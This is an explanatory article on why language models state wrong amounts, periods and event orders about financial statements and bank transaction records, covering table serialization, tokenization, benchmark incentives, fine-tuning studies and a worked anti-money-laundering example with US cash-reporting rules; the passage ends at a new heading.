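# Wrong amounts, dates and event orders in language models' answers about financial tables: causes, measurement and consistency checks

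## The errors in question, and an example to check

People who work with money now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize and answer questions about financial tables, such as a company's accounts or the list of payments through a bank account. Much of the output is right, but an answer can contain an amount that appears nowhere in the table, give last year's profit in place of this year's, or place a payment before the deposit that funded it. Models word these errors as smoothly as correct statements, so a reader usually has to go back to the table to catch them. In an early test, Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, had models explain financial terms and report historical stock prices, and found "serious hallucination behaviors".

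### Company accounts and bank records

A company reports its finances in three main statements. The balance sheet lists what the company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and what remains for the owners (equity) on a single date, and assets must equal liabilities plus equity. The income statement subtracts costs from revenue over a period to give a profit or loss, and the cash flow statement shows where cash came from and where it went over the same period. Balance sheet figures are stocks, amounts at a moment, such as the cash held on 31 December. Revenue and profit are flows, summed over a period, so a revenue figure means little without its period. Quarterly reports often print a year-to-date figure, covering the start of the financial year to the reporting date, beside the figure for the latest three months. A third-quarter report can therefore show three-month and nine-month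 revenue in neighbouring columns. Listed companies in the United States also tag their figures in XBRL, a machine-readable format that attaches to each amount the name of the item, its unit and the date or period it covers. In the printed table, much of this information appears only in headings, such as a year above a column or the words "in millions" at the top.

A bank's transaction record is simpler in form and usually much longer. Each row is one payment, with an amount, a time, a direction, a channel such as cash or wire, and often the other party's name. Banks have to watch these records for signs of money laundering. Software raises an alert when a payment or series of payments meets a rule, and an analyst decides whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching or escalate. If the suspicion still seems justified, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. In *Explainable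 AML Triage with LLMs* (AML is anti-money laundering), Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) describe an alert as containing the rule that triggered it, with its threshold and time window, the transactions in that window, what the bank knows about the customer, the bank's policies and its earlier cases. They have a language model draft the analyst's rationale from this material, and they treat amounts, timestamps, thresholds and ordering as the core of the reasoning. That seems right, because a typical laundering pattern consists almost entirely of such details, such as cash deposits of certain sizes followed soon afterwards by outgoing payments.

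### How a table reaches a model

A language model takes in text as a sequence, so before it can read accounts as text, software (or a person pasting from a spreadsheet) has to convert the two-dimensional tables into one long string. The most common format for this, according to the survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), is Markdown, which puts vertical bars between cells. Another survey, *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), also lists the web format HTML, the typesetting language LaTeX and the data format JSON. These formats differ in how much of the table's structure they keep. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) points out that Markdown flattens headings that span several columns, which are common in accounts, while HTML preserves them. However, in that paper's tests of August 2026, on two sets of questions about long documents, open-weight models of the Qwen, GLM and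 Gemma families did about as well with Markdown as with HTML, and sometimes a few points better. The same paper also supplies tables to models as compressed images instead of text.

*Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what happens when a table is written out as text. A staff table has three columns: employee, department and salary. Row by row, it becomes a header line followed by "Alice Sales 72000", "Bob Engineering 95000" and "Carla Finance 83000". Column by column, it becomes the three names after the word Employee, then the three departments, then "72000 95000 83000" after the word Salary. Both versions contain the same cells. To find Bob's salary in the row version, the model has to work out from the header that the third item in each row is the salary, though Bob and 95000 are close together.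 In the column version, the word Salary is next to the figures, but the model has to match Bob's place among the names with the same place among the salaries. In both cases, the model has to use position in the text to recover a link that a reader could see at once in the grid.

A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A short common word is usually one token. A longer number is usually several, and model families split numbers differently. In an example from *Benford's Curse* (2025), one kind of tokenizer makes every digit of 2718281.828459045 a token, while another produces 271, 828, 1, the decimal point, 828, 459 and 045. Mistral, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 use single-digit tokens, while Llama 3, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 use multi-digit tokens, according to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026). *Value-Aware Numerical Representations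 for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

Outsiders may have to infer how a commercial model splits numbers into tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) did this for two Claude models in September 2026 by adding one digit at a time to a number and counting the tokens. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on, which is consistent with the models grouping digits in threes from the left, but does not prove it. Grouped this way, 9500 would become 950 and 0, and 20500 would become 205 and 00, whereas accountants group digits from the right, as in 9,500 and 20,500. Such splits are one suspected cause of wrong amounts.

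### Hallucination and the four kinds of error

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that its source does not support. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the material the user supplied. In *FAITH*, a study of tables in annual reports, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from extrinsic hallucination, where a model answers from memory and gets established facts about the world wrong. They argue that intrinsic hallucination matters more in finance because the figures are often recent or private, so what a model remembers from its training is of little use and its answers need to match the document supplied.

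An answer can be split into claims, each a single checkable statement such as an amount, a count, a date or the order of two events. A claim about a table can fail in four ways. The example here is an imaginary income statement, in millions of dollars, with revenue of 150 for 2025 and 120 for 2024.

The most obvious error is an invented value. For example, an answer might give revenue for 2025 as $163 million when no cell contains that number and no sensible calculation on the cells produces it. A bank summary that lists a payment not recorded in any row contains the same kind of error.

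A value from the wrong cell is harder to spot. "Revenue in 2025 was $120 million" uses a real figure from the table, so a reader who only searches the table for 120 will find it. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues traced wrong answers to their source and found that most were values from other cells of the same table. They tested three small models on artificial tables filled with unique values, so the result shows that this error exists and can account for most wrong answers, but not how often a current model makes it on real accounts.

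A model can read every cell correctly and still calculate wrongly. In the example, revenue grew from 120 to 150, an increase of 30, which is 25% of 120. Dividing the 30 by 150 instead gives the wrong answer of 20%. Calculation errors also include wrong sums, differences and counts, though people tend not to think of counting as calculation.

The fourth kind of error is to give a correct value the wrong time or meaning. "Revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $150 million" copies the correct cell but describes a year's revenue as a quarter's. Similar mistakes include calling the 150 a profit and getting the scale wrong, as in $150 for $150 million. Companies' own prose could contain scale errors too. When Zhang and colleagues chose sentences for their test, they had to guard against text that gives $500 thousand where the table gives $500 million. In a transaction record, an answer can make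 this kind of error by copying two timestamps correctly but writing "before" instead of "after", or by copying an amount correctly but placing it on the wrong side of a limit.

These types of error are not always easy to tell apart. A period error is a correct figure taken from, or assigned to, the wrong reporting period. If a model writes "Revenue in 2025 was $120 million" when that was the 2024 figure, it may have read the wrong column, or it may have read the right one and written the wrong year. The answer alone does not show which happened. The difference doesn't matter for finding the error, but anyone correcting it has to decide whether to change the amount or the year.

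All four are hallucinations under the definition above, because the table does not support the claim. Most are also intrinsic, meaning that the table contradicts the claim. The exception is an invented value for something the table does not cover, such as a number of employees in an answer about an income statement.

Published studies define hallucination differently. Zhang and colleagues use a broad definition. They hide a number in a sentence from an annual report, ask a model to restore it from the report's tables, and count both failed lookups and failed calculations as intrinsic hallucinations. *FRED* (2025), a paper on detecting and correcting hallucinations in financial text, is similarly broad, and its error types include numerical errors and temporal errors (wrong dates, fiscal years or order of events). *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test built on American company filings, uses a narrower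 definition. It treats hallucination as one class of generation error, covering invented numbers, years, comparisons and trends, and has separate classes for overgeneral conclusions and for failures to combine evidence.

*FinSAgent* (2026), a system that answers questions about the same sort of filings, puts errors in numerical precision, errors in units and scales, and the use of data from the wrong fiscal period in a finance-specific group outside hallucination. Torres and colleagues also separate numerical errors from hallucination. They use "numerical inconsistency" for wrong amounts, totals, thresholds and temporal order, and reserve "policy hallucination" for claims about a bank policy that the policy documents do not contain.

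Writing $150 instead of $150 million would thus raise the hallucination rate in one study but not in another. In *FinSAgent*'s results of July 2026, errors of numerical precision made up 15% of the system's mistakes on one set of questions, and none of them were counted as hallucinations. A system with a low hallucination rate can therefore still make the errors that readers of accounts worry about, and two such rates are comparable only if the studies count the same kinds of error.

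### Six transactions and a faulty summary

The records below are an invented example. They show all the activity on one account at an American bank between 2 and 9 March 2026. Times are in the bank's local time.

| Record | Date | Time | Transaction | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 March | 09:14 | Cash in | $9,500 |
| D2 | 3 March | 16:40 | Cash in | $9,800 |
| D3 | 5 March | 11:02 | Cash in | $9,700 |
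| W1 | 5 March | 15:30 | Wire out | $18,000 |
| D4 | 9 March | 10:05 | Cash in | $9,900 |
| W2 | 9 March | 10:50 | Wire out | $20,500 |

An analyst asks a language model to summarise the activity, and the model writes:

> Between 2 and 9 March the customer made five cash deposits totalling $39,800, each above the $10,000 reporting threshold. The first wire left before the third deposit, and $38,500 was wired out within 24 hours of the last deposit.

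The summary contains five errors. A reader can find most of them using only the six rows, but checking the remark about the reporting threshold also requires a rule that is not in the table.

That rule is in the US federal regulations, under *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition. With some exceptions, a bank must file a currency transaction report on each deposit, withdrawal or other payment that involves currency "of more than $10,000". A deposit of exactly $10,000 therefore does not require a report. Currency here means coins and banknotes, so a wire transfer does not count towards the amount.

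Splitting cash into smaller deposits on the same day does not avoid the report. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and either the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits of $6,000 on a Tuesday morning and $5,000 that afternoon therefore require a report, but would not if the second were made on Wednesday. Deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day, so $6,000 on a Saturday and $5,000 on the following Monday are added together. A separate provision, eCFR's *Structured transactions*, forbids anyone to cause a bank to miss a required report in order to evade the rule, which is why analysts are interested in repeated deposits just under the limit. Suspicious activity reports have different thresholds, $2,000 or $5,000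 in certain cases, so "reporting threshold" is ambiguous unless the amount or the type of report is given.

The rule requiring reports of currency transactions above $10,000 is still in force. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers it, confirmed this in its *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* of 2 September 2026. Until 1 March 2027, the order also requires certain money services businesses near the south-western border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

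The $10,000 reporting threshold may rise. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025), and in March 2026 a House committee reported a bill to update the thresholds (U.S. Congress, *H. R. 1799*, 2026). In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on its own increases (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). For deposits made in March 2026, the figure to check against is still $10,000.

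## Why models state wrong amounts

The same wrong amount can have more than one cause. The four cash deposits in the example account add up to $38,900, but the summary gives $39,800. The model may have added incorrectly, or it may have reached the right total and swapped two digits when writing it. Researchers can seldom identify the cause from a single answer, so they change one thing at a time, such as the layout of a table or the text a model trains on, and count the resulting errors.

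Tests on company filings give some idea of which causes matter most. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, put 1,000 questions about 90 American filings to ten open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each question asked for one number and came with three pages. The model had to name the page and quote a passage containing the number, and a program checked that the passage was there. In these tests, run in November 2026, 944 wrong answers to answerable questions passed every check. In 57% of them the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, in 30% the figure came from another period or column of the right line, and in 13% it belonged to the wrong item. The count excludes numbers that appear nowhere on the pages, because they could not pass the checks, and calculation errors, because no question required a calculation.

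### Guessing when the value is absent

If a model is given only an income statement and asked how many employees the company has, it should reply that the figure is not in the table, but models sometimes supply a number anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes this error to both stages of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the sorting if one treats a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

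error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might plausibly write, and δ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are. V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong (a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones), and ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. A model that cannot tell true from false on some subject will therefore also write falsehoods about it, even if its training text contained no errors. The clearest cases are facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A small company's headcount is a fact of the same sort.

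Developers then train the model further, often to reduce such errors, and judge it by its test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 points on average, and even one with a 1% chance earns more than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

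"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). An answer with a 60% chance of being right would therefore lose 0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better.

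Training on human preferences may also push models toward confident answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and the reward models that score answers during training learn this preference.

The argument that exam-style scoring encourages guessing rests on proofs and a survey of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, so the effect is plausible but not demonstrated. The incentive also does not set a fixed rate of hallucination. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations, though they still occur.

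Some models guess much more often than others when answering questions about filings. For 125 of Nandula's questions, the requested figure was not on the pages and the correct response was "not found". The ten models gave this response between 77.6% and 100% of the time. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 always abstained on these questions, but it answered only 42.3% of the answerable ones correctly. Across the ten models, 73 guesses passed every check. The program accepted only numbers that appeared in a genuine quotation, so these guesses were real figures from the filing, wrongly presented as the requested figure.

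A checker can recognise a guess if the amount is invented, or if it appears in the table beside a label that does not match the question. Asking again sometimes exposes a guess too, because the answer changes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one person's birthday, they got three different wrong dates. But a model can also invent the same amount repeatedly, so a stable answer does not prove that the table supports it.

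### Amounts memorised in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it write like an analyst. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (September 2026), Li and Liu tested whether this makes a model's figures more reliable. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model from a 2023 family. They trained one on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial language, such as summaries and lists of risk factors. They trained the other on the same examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises, meant to improve its numeracy.

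All three versions summarised the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from American annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, though some of these had percentages. The 80 synthetic texts with amounts resembled tables and were very short, with a median length of 38 tokens, while all the others were prose.

Li and Liu sort fabrications by how hard they are to detect. An overt fabrication has a currency marker, as in "USD 1.3 billion", so a simple pattern search can find it. An amount without a marker, such as "3.3 billion", is harder to detect because someone has to extract it and compare it with the source. A claim that implies a quantity without stating one, such as "maintained stable debt levels", is the hardest to detect.

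The share of summaries with an invented currency amount rose from 5.4% for the original model to 82.5% after training on financial language, and to 90.8% when numeracy training was added. Li and Liu's abstract gives 98% for the last figure, but the count in the body of the paper, 218 of 240 summaries, matches 90.8%. For amounts without a currency marker, the share rose from 3.3% to 34.6% and then to 45.8%. For implied claims, it fell from 17.9% to 3.8% and then rose to 13.3%, but Li and Liu attribute most of the original model's 17.9% to faithful paraphrases that their software flagged by mistake.

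The currency count has a similar weakness. A fabrication is defined as a value that nobody can trace to the input, but the software looks for numbers with currency markers. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of annual reports with amounts, which Li and Liu inspected and judged to be correct copies. Two people then checked the outputs for a sample of 50 texts. The software had wrongly flagged 13% of the outputs that both considered free of invented currency amounts, and had missed about 1% of the real fabrications. The paper's counts for the original model also add up to 15 of 240, or 6.3%, rather than 5.4%.

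This problem mostly doesn't arise with texts that contain no amounts, because any amount in their summaries must be invented. The software flagged the following shares of summaries for a currency amount, by type of text.

| Text to summarise | Number | Original model | Financial language | Numeracy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Annual reports, no amounts | 40 | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
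| Short synthetic tables, with amounts | 80 | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Annual reports, with amounts | 40 | 35% | 90% | 85% |

Across all texts without amounts, the rate rose from 0.8% to 96.7% after the language training. This is the clearest result in the study, and it shows by experiment that fine-tuning can teach a model to invent amounts. The evidence that numeracy training worsens the problem is weaker, because the whole increase comes from the short synthetic tables. On annual reports, the number of flagged summaries fell from 72 to 62 of 80.

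The numeracy version might have done worse simply because it had seen more examples. To test this, Li and Liu trained a control on the same number of examples, 3,500, all of financial language. Its rate was 64.6%, lower than the rate after 1,000 examples, and they conclude that the kind of data made the difference. But on all 27 synthetic inputs in one inspection, the control repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit, which left little room for invented amounts. Li and Liu accept that this makes the 64.6% too low. They are wrong to treat the 26-point gap between the control and the numeracy version as unaffected, because an artificially low rate for the control widens that gap.

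Li and Liu call the main mechanism template injection, in which the model inserts memorised amounts whatever the input contains. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the language-trained version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the numeracy version's. The original model never wrote either. One input gave 142% growth in a company's data centre revenue and no dollar figures. The original model repeated the 142%, while the language-trained version gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million. Li and Liu did not trace these amounts to particular training examples, so memorisation is an inference, but other explanations seem unlikely when such an odd amount appears in half of one version's summaries.

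Comparing an answer with its source will show that an injected amount is unsupported. To recognise the cause, a checker has to compare answers about unrelated documents and look for amounts that recur. Another quick test is to give the model a few texts without amounts. It is uncertain how far the finding extends. Li and Liu suggest that larger models might invent fewer amounts, or might invent more plausible ones that are harder to detect. The study also has little bearing on general-purpose models that have not been fine-tuned on financial text.

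### Reading the wrong row or column

When the table does contain the answer, the model still has to find the right cell. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues tested how much this depends on the way software writes the table out. They used tables of 256 cells in five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns, and wrote each one out both row by row and column by column, like the staff table in the earlier example. Scores were 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row version on the tallest tables, and 35 to 59 points higher with the column version on the widest. The cells and questions were the same, so the layout must account for the difference.

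The wrong answers also depended on the layout. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was given the widest tables row by row, its answer came from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. When it was given the tallest tables column by column, its answer came from the correct column 77% of the time and from the correct row 7% of the time. In both cases, the model tended to miss the row or column whose cells were separated in the text.

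Models usually receive accounts as row-by-row text, so from these results we should expect answers that name the right item but give a figure from the wrong column, particularly in wide tables. In a separate run with row-by-row text, each doubling of the number of columns multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.4, while doubling the number of rows multiplied them by 0.8. The effect of layout is well established for the three small models in the experiment, but what happens inside them to produce it is unknown.

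Nandula's test contains an example of the predicted error in a real filing. Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. It quoted the correct line, which contains the figures (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145, with brackets for negative amounts. It answered −2,874, but the correct figure was the next one, 3,145.

Larger models also make wrong-cell errors. *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark paper published in June, examined outputs from several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In many lookup errors, the model took a plausible value from the right column but the wrong row, whereas row-by-row text led to the opposite error in the experiment above. Some questions set a condition on the row, and models missing that condition would explain part of the difference.

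An amount points to a wrong-cell error when it exactly matches a cell whose row or column heading conflicts with the claim. Searching for the number alone can return several cells, because numbers recur. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) examines a long document of rupee figures in which 58,791 numbers take only 15,960 different values, so each value occurs about 3.7 times on average.

### Losing the scale

Accounts usually state the scale only in a heading, so to report a figure of 150 correctly, a model has to combine it with "in millions" from a line that may be far away. In the rupee document, some headings give amounts in lakh (hundreds of thousands) and others in crore (tens of millions). *Beyond Top-K* measured a median distance of 13 lines, and a maximum of 143, from each figure back to the heading that gives its scale.

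The distance between a figure and its heading matters most when software splits a long document into passages and gives the model only the few that seem relevant. A passage can easily contain the figure without its heading. The model then receives a plausible number with no indication of whether it is in lakh or crore, which differ by a factor of 100.

But models also make scale errors when the page states the unit. Nandula found only 30 answerable questions whose page did not state it. Excluding those questions reduced the share of scale and unit errors among the wrong answers that passed the checks only from 57% to 54%. Giving the model the heading is therefore necessary, but it does not solve the problem.

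*Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a typical case in which a model extracts the right digits for a company's revenue but omits "in millions". The paper gives the error as a factor of 1,000, but a reader who takes the answer as plain dollars would be off by a factor of a million.

Converting between units causes a related error. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) reports that models of roughly 35 billion parameters sometimes found the right values in Chinese financial statements but misplaced the decimal point when converting them to units of 10,000 yuan. In one case, a model gave −1936.82 instead of −19368.16. Unlike a model that drops "in millions", this one attempted the conversion.

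Letting models reason at length before answering seems to help. Nandula compared reasoning modes with plain or low-effort answers for five of the ten models, and all five gave fewer wrong answers that passed the checks when reasoning. The count fell from 112 to 56 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from 36 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B. The published totals do not separate scale errors from the rest, so they do not show which kind of error reasoning removed. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B also answered fewer questions correctly, mainly because it often reached the limit on reasoning length.

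Direct counts show that small models often get the scale wrong. A distant heading is a plausible cause, but a proper test would need the same table with its heading in different places. The cause matters less for a checker, because scale errors are easy to recognise. The digits match the table, and the ratio between the two amounts is a power of ten, such as 1,000 when thousands are mistaken for millions or 100 when lakh is mistaken for crore. Zhang and colleagues also counted such errors in *FAITH*.

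### Arithmetic, token by token

Financial tables often omit totals, differences and growth rates, so the model has to calculate them. A model without a calculator writes the result from left to right. People adding on paper start from the right, so they know each carry before writing the next digit. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists this mismatch in direction and the splitting of numbers into tokens among the causes of wrong arithmetic.

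Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested how the way numbers are split into tokens affects addition. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. These models group digits in threes from the left, so the inputs become 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer becomes 118, 315, 36. The groups do not line up by place value, because 830 and 352 are in units of ten thousand while 118 is in units of a hundred thousand. Commas make the groups line up, as in 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536. Adding them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

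Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well as commas, so the grouping of digits mattered rather than the familiar look of the number. Without separators, GPT-3.5 was right 8.25% of the time when the answer had more digits than either input. Nearly all its wrong answers in these cases had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference, which is evidence against carrying as the main difficulty for that model.

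Printed accounts have commas, but data exports often do not, so the same amount can reach a model in either form. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among later commercial models, GPT-4o uses one token for each group of digits in 922,436.38, while Gemini 2.5 Pro uses one for each digit. It also reports that accuracy drops substantially when the same sums appear in less common scripts or formats. The formats tested included the Indian 9,22,436.38.

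Simple addition is no longer much of an obstacle for language models. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition and subtraction. One of them splits numbers into single-digit tokens, and the others use multi-digit tokens. Experiments have proven that the way numbers are split into tokens caused wrong amounts in models from 2023, but it is probably a minor cause in today's models, except in long or unusual calculations.

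Counting is a related problem. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. They point out that models read such a word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. A model that reports five deposits when the table has four may have skipped the equivalent step of listing them. Counting rows is a different task from counting letters, though, so the two errors shouldn't be expected to be equally common.

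#### What a calculator or code changes

If the model writes a short program and a computer runs it, token-by-token addition can no longer cause errors. But the model still chooses the numbers, the formula and the units. If it divides by the wrong year's revenue, as in the earlier growth example, the program will return the same wrong answer, 20%.

*FinanceReasoning* (2025) classifies 80 financial problems that DeepSeek-R1 still got wrong when it wrote code. The model made calculation errors, such as wrong unit conversions, percentage formats or signs, in 32 of them. It applied a wrong formula in 21, misunderstood the problem in 20 and extracted a wrong number in 7. Because the sample contains only failures, it does not show how many errors the code prevented. *FinChain* (2025) examined six models on 200 questions and found that the stronger ones failed mainly because of wrong arithmetic or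 misapplied formulas, while weaker ones also invented steps that the question did not support.

A checker can recognise a calculation error by repeating the calculation with the cells cited in the answer. If the cells are right and the result differs, the fault is in the arithmetic, the formula or the rounding. A result that is off by one in a single digit, at the edge of a group of three digits, suggests that the model added the numbers token by token. Singh and Strouse found that pattern in nearly all the remaining errors after excluding those in the fourth digit. If the model used code, the checker can read the program to see which numbers and formula the model chose.

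### Looking for the error inside the model

All this evidence comes from comparing models' inputs with their outputs. In *Dissecting the Ledger*, Mirajkar (2025) tried to find where inside a model a financial calculation goes wrong. Mirajkar tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers (successive stages of processing), on ConvFinQA, a set of numerical questions about company reports. The tests used causal tracing, which involves recording a model's internal states on an intact question, running the model again on a corrupted version, and restoring the recorded states one at a time. If restoring a state makes the correct answer more probable, that state must have carried useful information.

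Restoring states at the positions of the numbers had an effect in layers 12 to 30, and Mirajkar interprets these layers as the place where the model calculates. The largest single effect was in layer 46, at the last token of the question, where restoring the state raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.73 percentage points. When Mirajkar set the contribution of layer 46 to zero, the probability of the wrong answer fell from 5.22% to 0.95%, a relative drop of about 82%.

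Mirajkar's experiment shows that layer 46 influences what GPT-2 XL writes. The paper's term "Liar Circuit" implies that the layer is a source of errors, but disabling a layer so close to the output could make any answer less probable, and Mirajkar does not report what happened to the correct answer. Mirajkar used only five prompts to check that the pattern holds across questions, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models. The cause Mirajkar infers is therefore still a hypothesis. Mirajkar also trained an error detector on layer 46, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) is a later attempt to detect financial errors from internal states.

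*InterpDetect* points to a different cause in Qwen3-0.6b, a small newer model. When it answered financial questions with the evidence supplied, its hallucinations often arose because later layers added too much knowledge from training. If larger models do the same, some wrong amounts will be figures that were correct in the training text, such as a company's revenue from an older report. A checker could recognise such a figure by finding it in a published filing other than the one the user supplied.

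## Why models get periods, dates, order and thresholds wrong

A model can give a figure for the wrong period by reading a neighbouring column, as Qwen3.5-9B did with Bank of America's filing. Sometimes no column covers the period, and the model has to derive the figure from other columns.

### Periods that no column covers

Suppose a company had revenue of 540 in the first half of 2026, 1,000 in the whole of 2025 and 480 in the first half of 2025, all in millions of dollars. Analysts often want the latest twelve months of trading, which they call the trailing twelve months. Here that means July 2025 to June 2026. Revenue in the second half of 2025 was 1,000 − 480 = 520, and adding the 540 gives 1,060. In general,

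trailing twelve months = this year to date + last full year − last year to the same date

A model that reports only the annual figure will answer 1,000. One that doubles the latest half-year will answer 1,080, and one that omits the subtraction will answer 1,540. The first two are close enough to the correct 1,060 that a reader may not question them.

Figures for a single quarter can require subtraction too. If revenue was 250 in the first quarter of 2026 and 540 in the first half, revenue in the second quarter was 540 − 250 = 290. A model that gives 540 for the second quarter overstates revenue by 86%. Subtraction is needed more often for cash flow than for revenue, because American quarterly reports typically give cash flow only for the year to date. The fourth quarter seldom has its own report, so an analyst has to subtract the nine-month figure from the annual one.

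To calculate year-on-year growth for the second quarter from six-month totals, a model must subtract first-quarter revenue in both years. Suppose revenue was 480 in the first half of 2025, including 230 in the first quarter. Second-quarter revenue was then 250, and a rise to 290 in the second quarter of 2026 is growth of 16%. A model that subtracts first-quarter revenue for 2026 but not for 2025 compares 290 with 480 and reports a fall of 40%.

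Stocks need no such subtraction, because the cash held on 30 June is a single amount, but their comparison column can cause errors. An interim income statement normally compares the current figure with the one for the same months of the previous year, while the balance sheet in the same report normally uses the close of the last financial year. To calculate how much net assets grew over the year to 31 March, a model needs the balance from the previous 31 March, which is in an older report, rather than the 31 December balance in the neighbouring column.

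Some ratios combine a stock with a flow, such as profit as a percentage of assets. The usual method averages the opening and closing assets and, for part of a year, scales the profit up to twelve months. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* gives an example with nine months of profit, where multiplying the profit by 4/3 and dividing by average assets gives a return of 1.217%. A model that divided by closing assets answered 1.208%.

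### FinIndices, a test of period arithmetic

That paper, published in July 2026 by Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University, introduces a test called FinIndices, the most detailed measurement of such errors so far. The test draws on the full financial statements of 829 listed companies over 28 reporting periods and covers 384 indicators, from working capital to trailing-twelve-month expenses. The statements supplied with a question average about 16,000 tokens and often include reports that the question does not need. A program calculated the answers, then three experts audited 684 test questions and corrected the errors they found. The final test set has 640 questions.

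Of these questions, 483 require a single value and 157 require a whole table, with an average of 7.75 values per table. Each model answered every question both with and without the formula for the indicator. The table below gives the percentage of questions that four of the strongest models answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Single value, with formula | Table, with formula | Single value, no formula | Table, no formula |
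|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6 | 70.7 | 64.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5 | 72.8 | 58.2 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 66.9 | 60.9 | 34.2 |

The paper concludes that models lack the accounting knowledge to work without a formula, and that producing a whole table uses up their capacity to reason.

The first has good support, since every model in the table did much worse without formulas. But period arithmetic accounts for little of the drop. Without formulas, Gemini answered about 51 fewer of the 157 tables correctly, and 44 of those losses were in categories that the paper does not class as temporal. Many involved ratios of a flow to a stock, where the formula also specifies averaging the opening and closing balances. Dividing by the closing balance is a common simplification, so some of the answers marked wrong may only follow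 a different convention from the answer key.

Among questions that ask for a single value, those that combine several periods were hard even with the formula. In the category that contains most of the trailing-twelve-month questions, Gemini scored 59.3% with formulas and 51.9% without. GPT-5.4, an older model than the one in the table, scored 58.3% with formulas and 38.8% without. These questions also require the model to classify items in the accounts, so the scores do not measure arithmetic alone.

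#### Do tables themselves cause errors?

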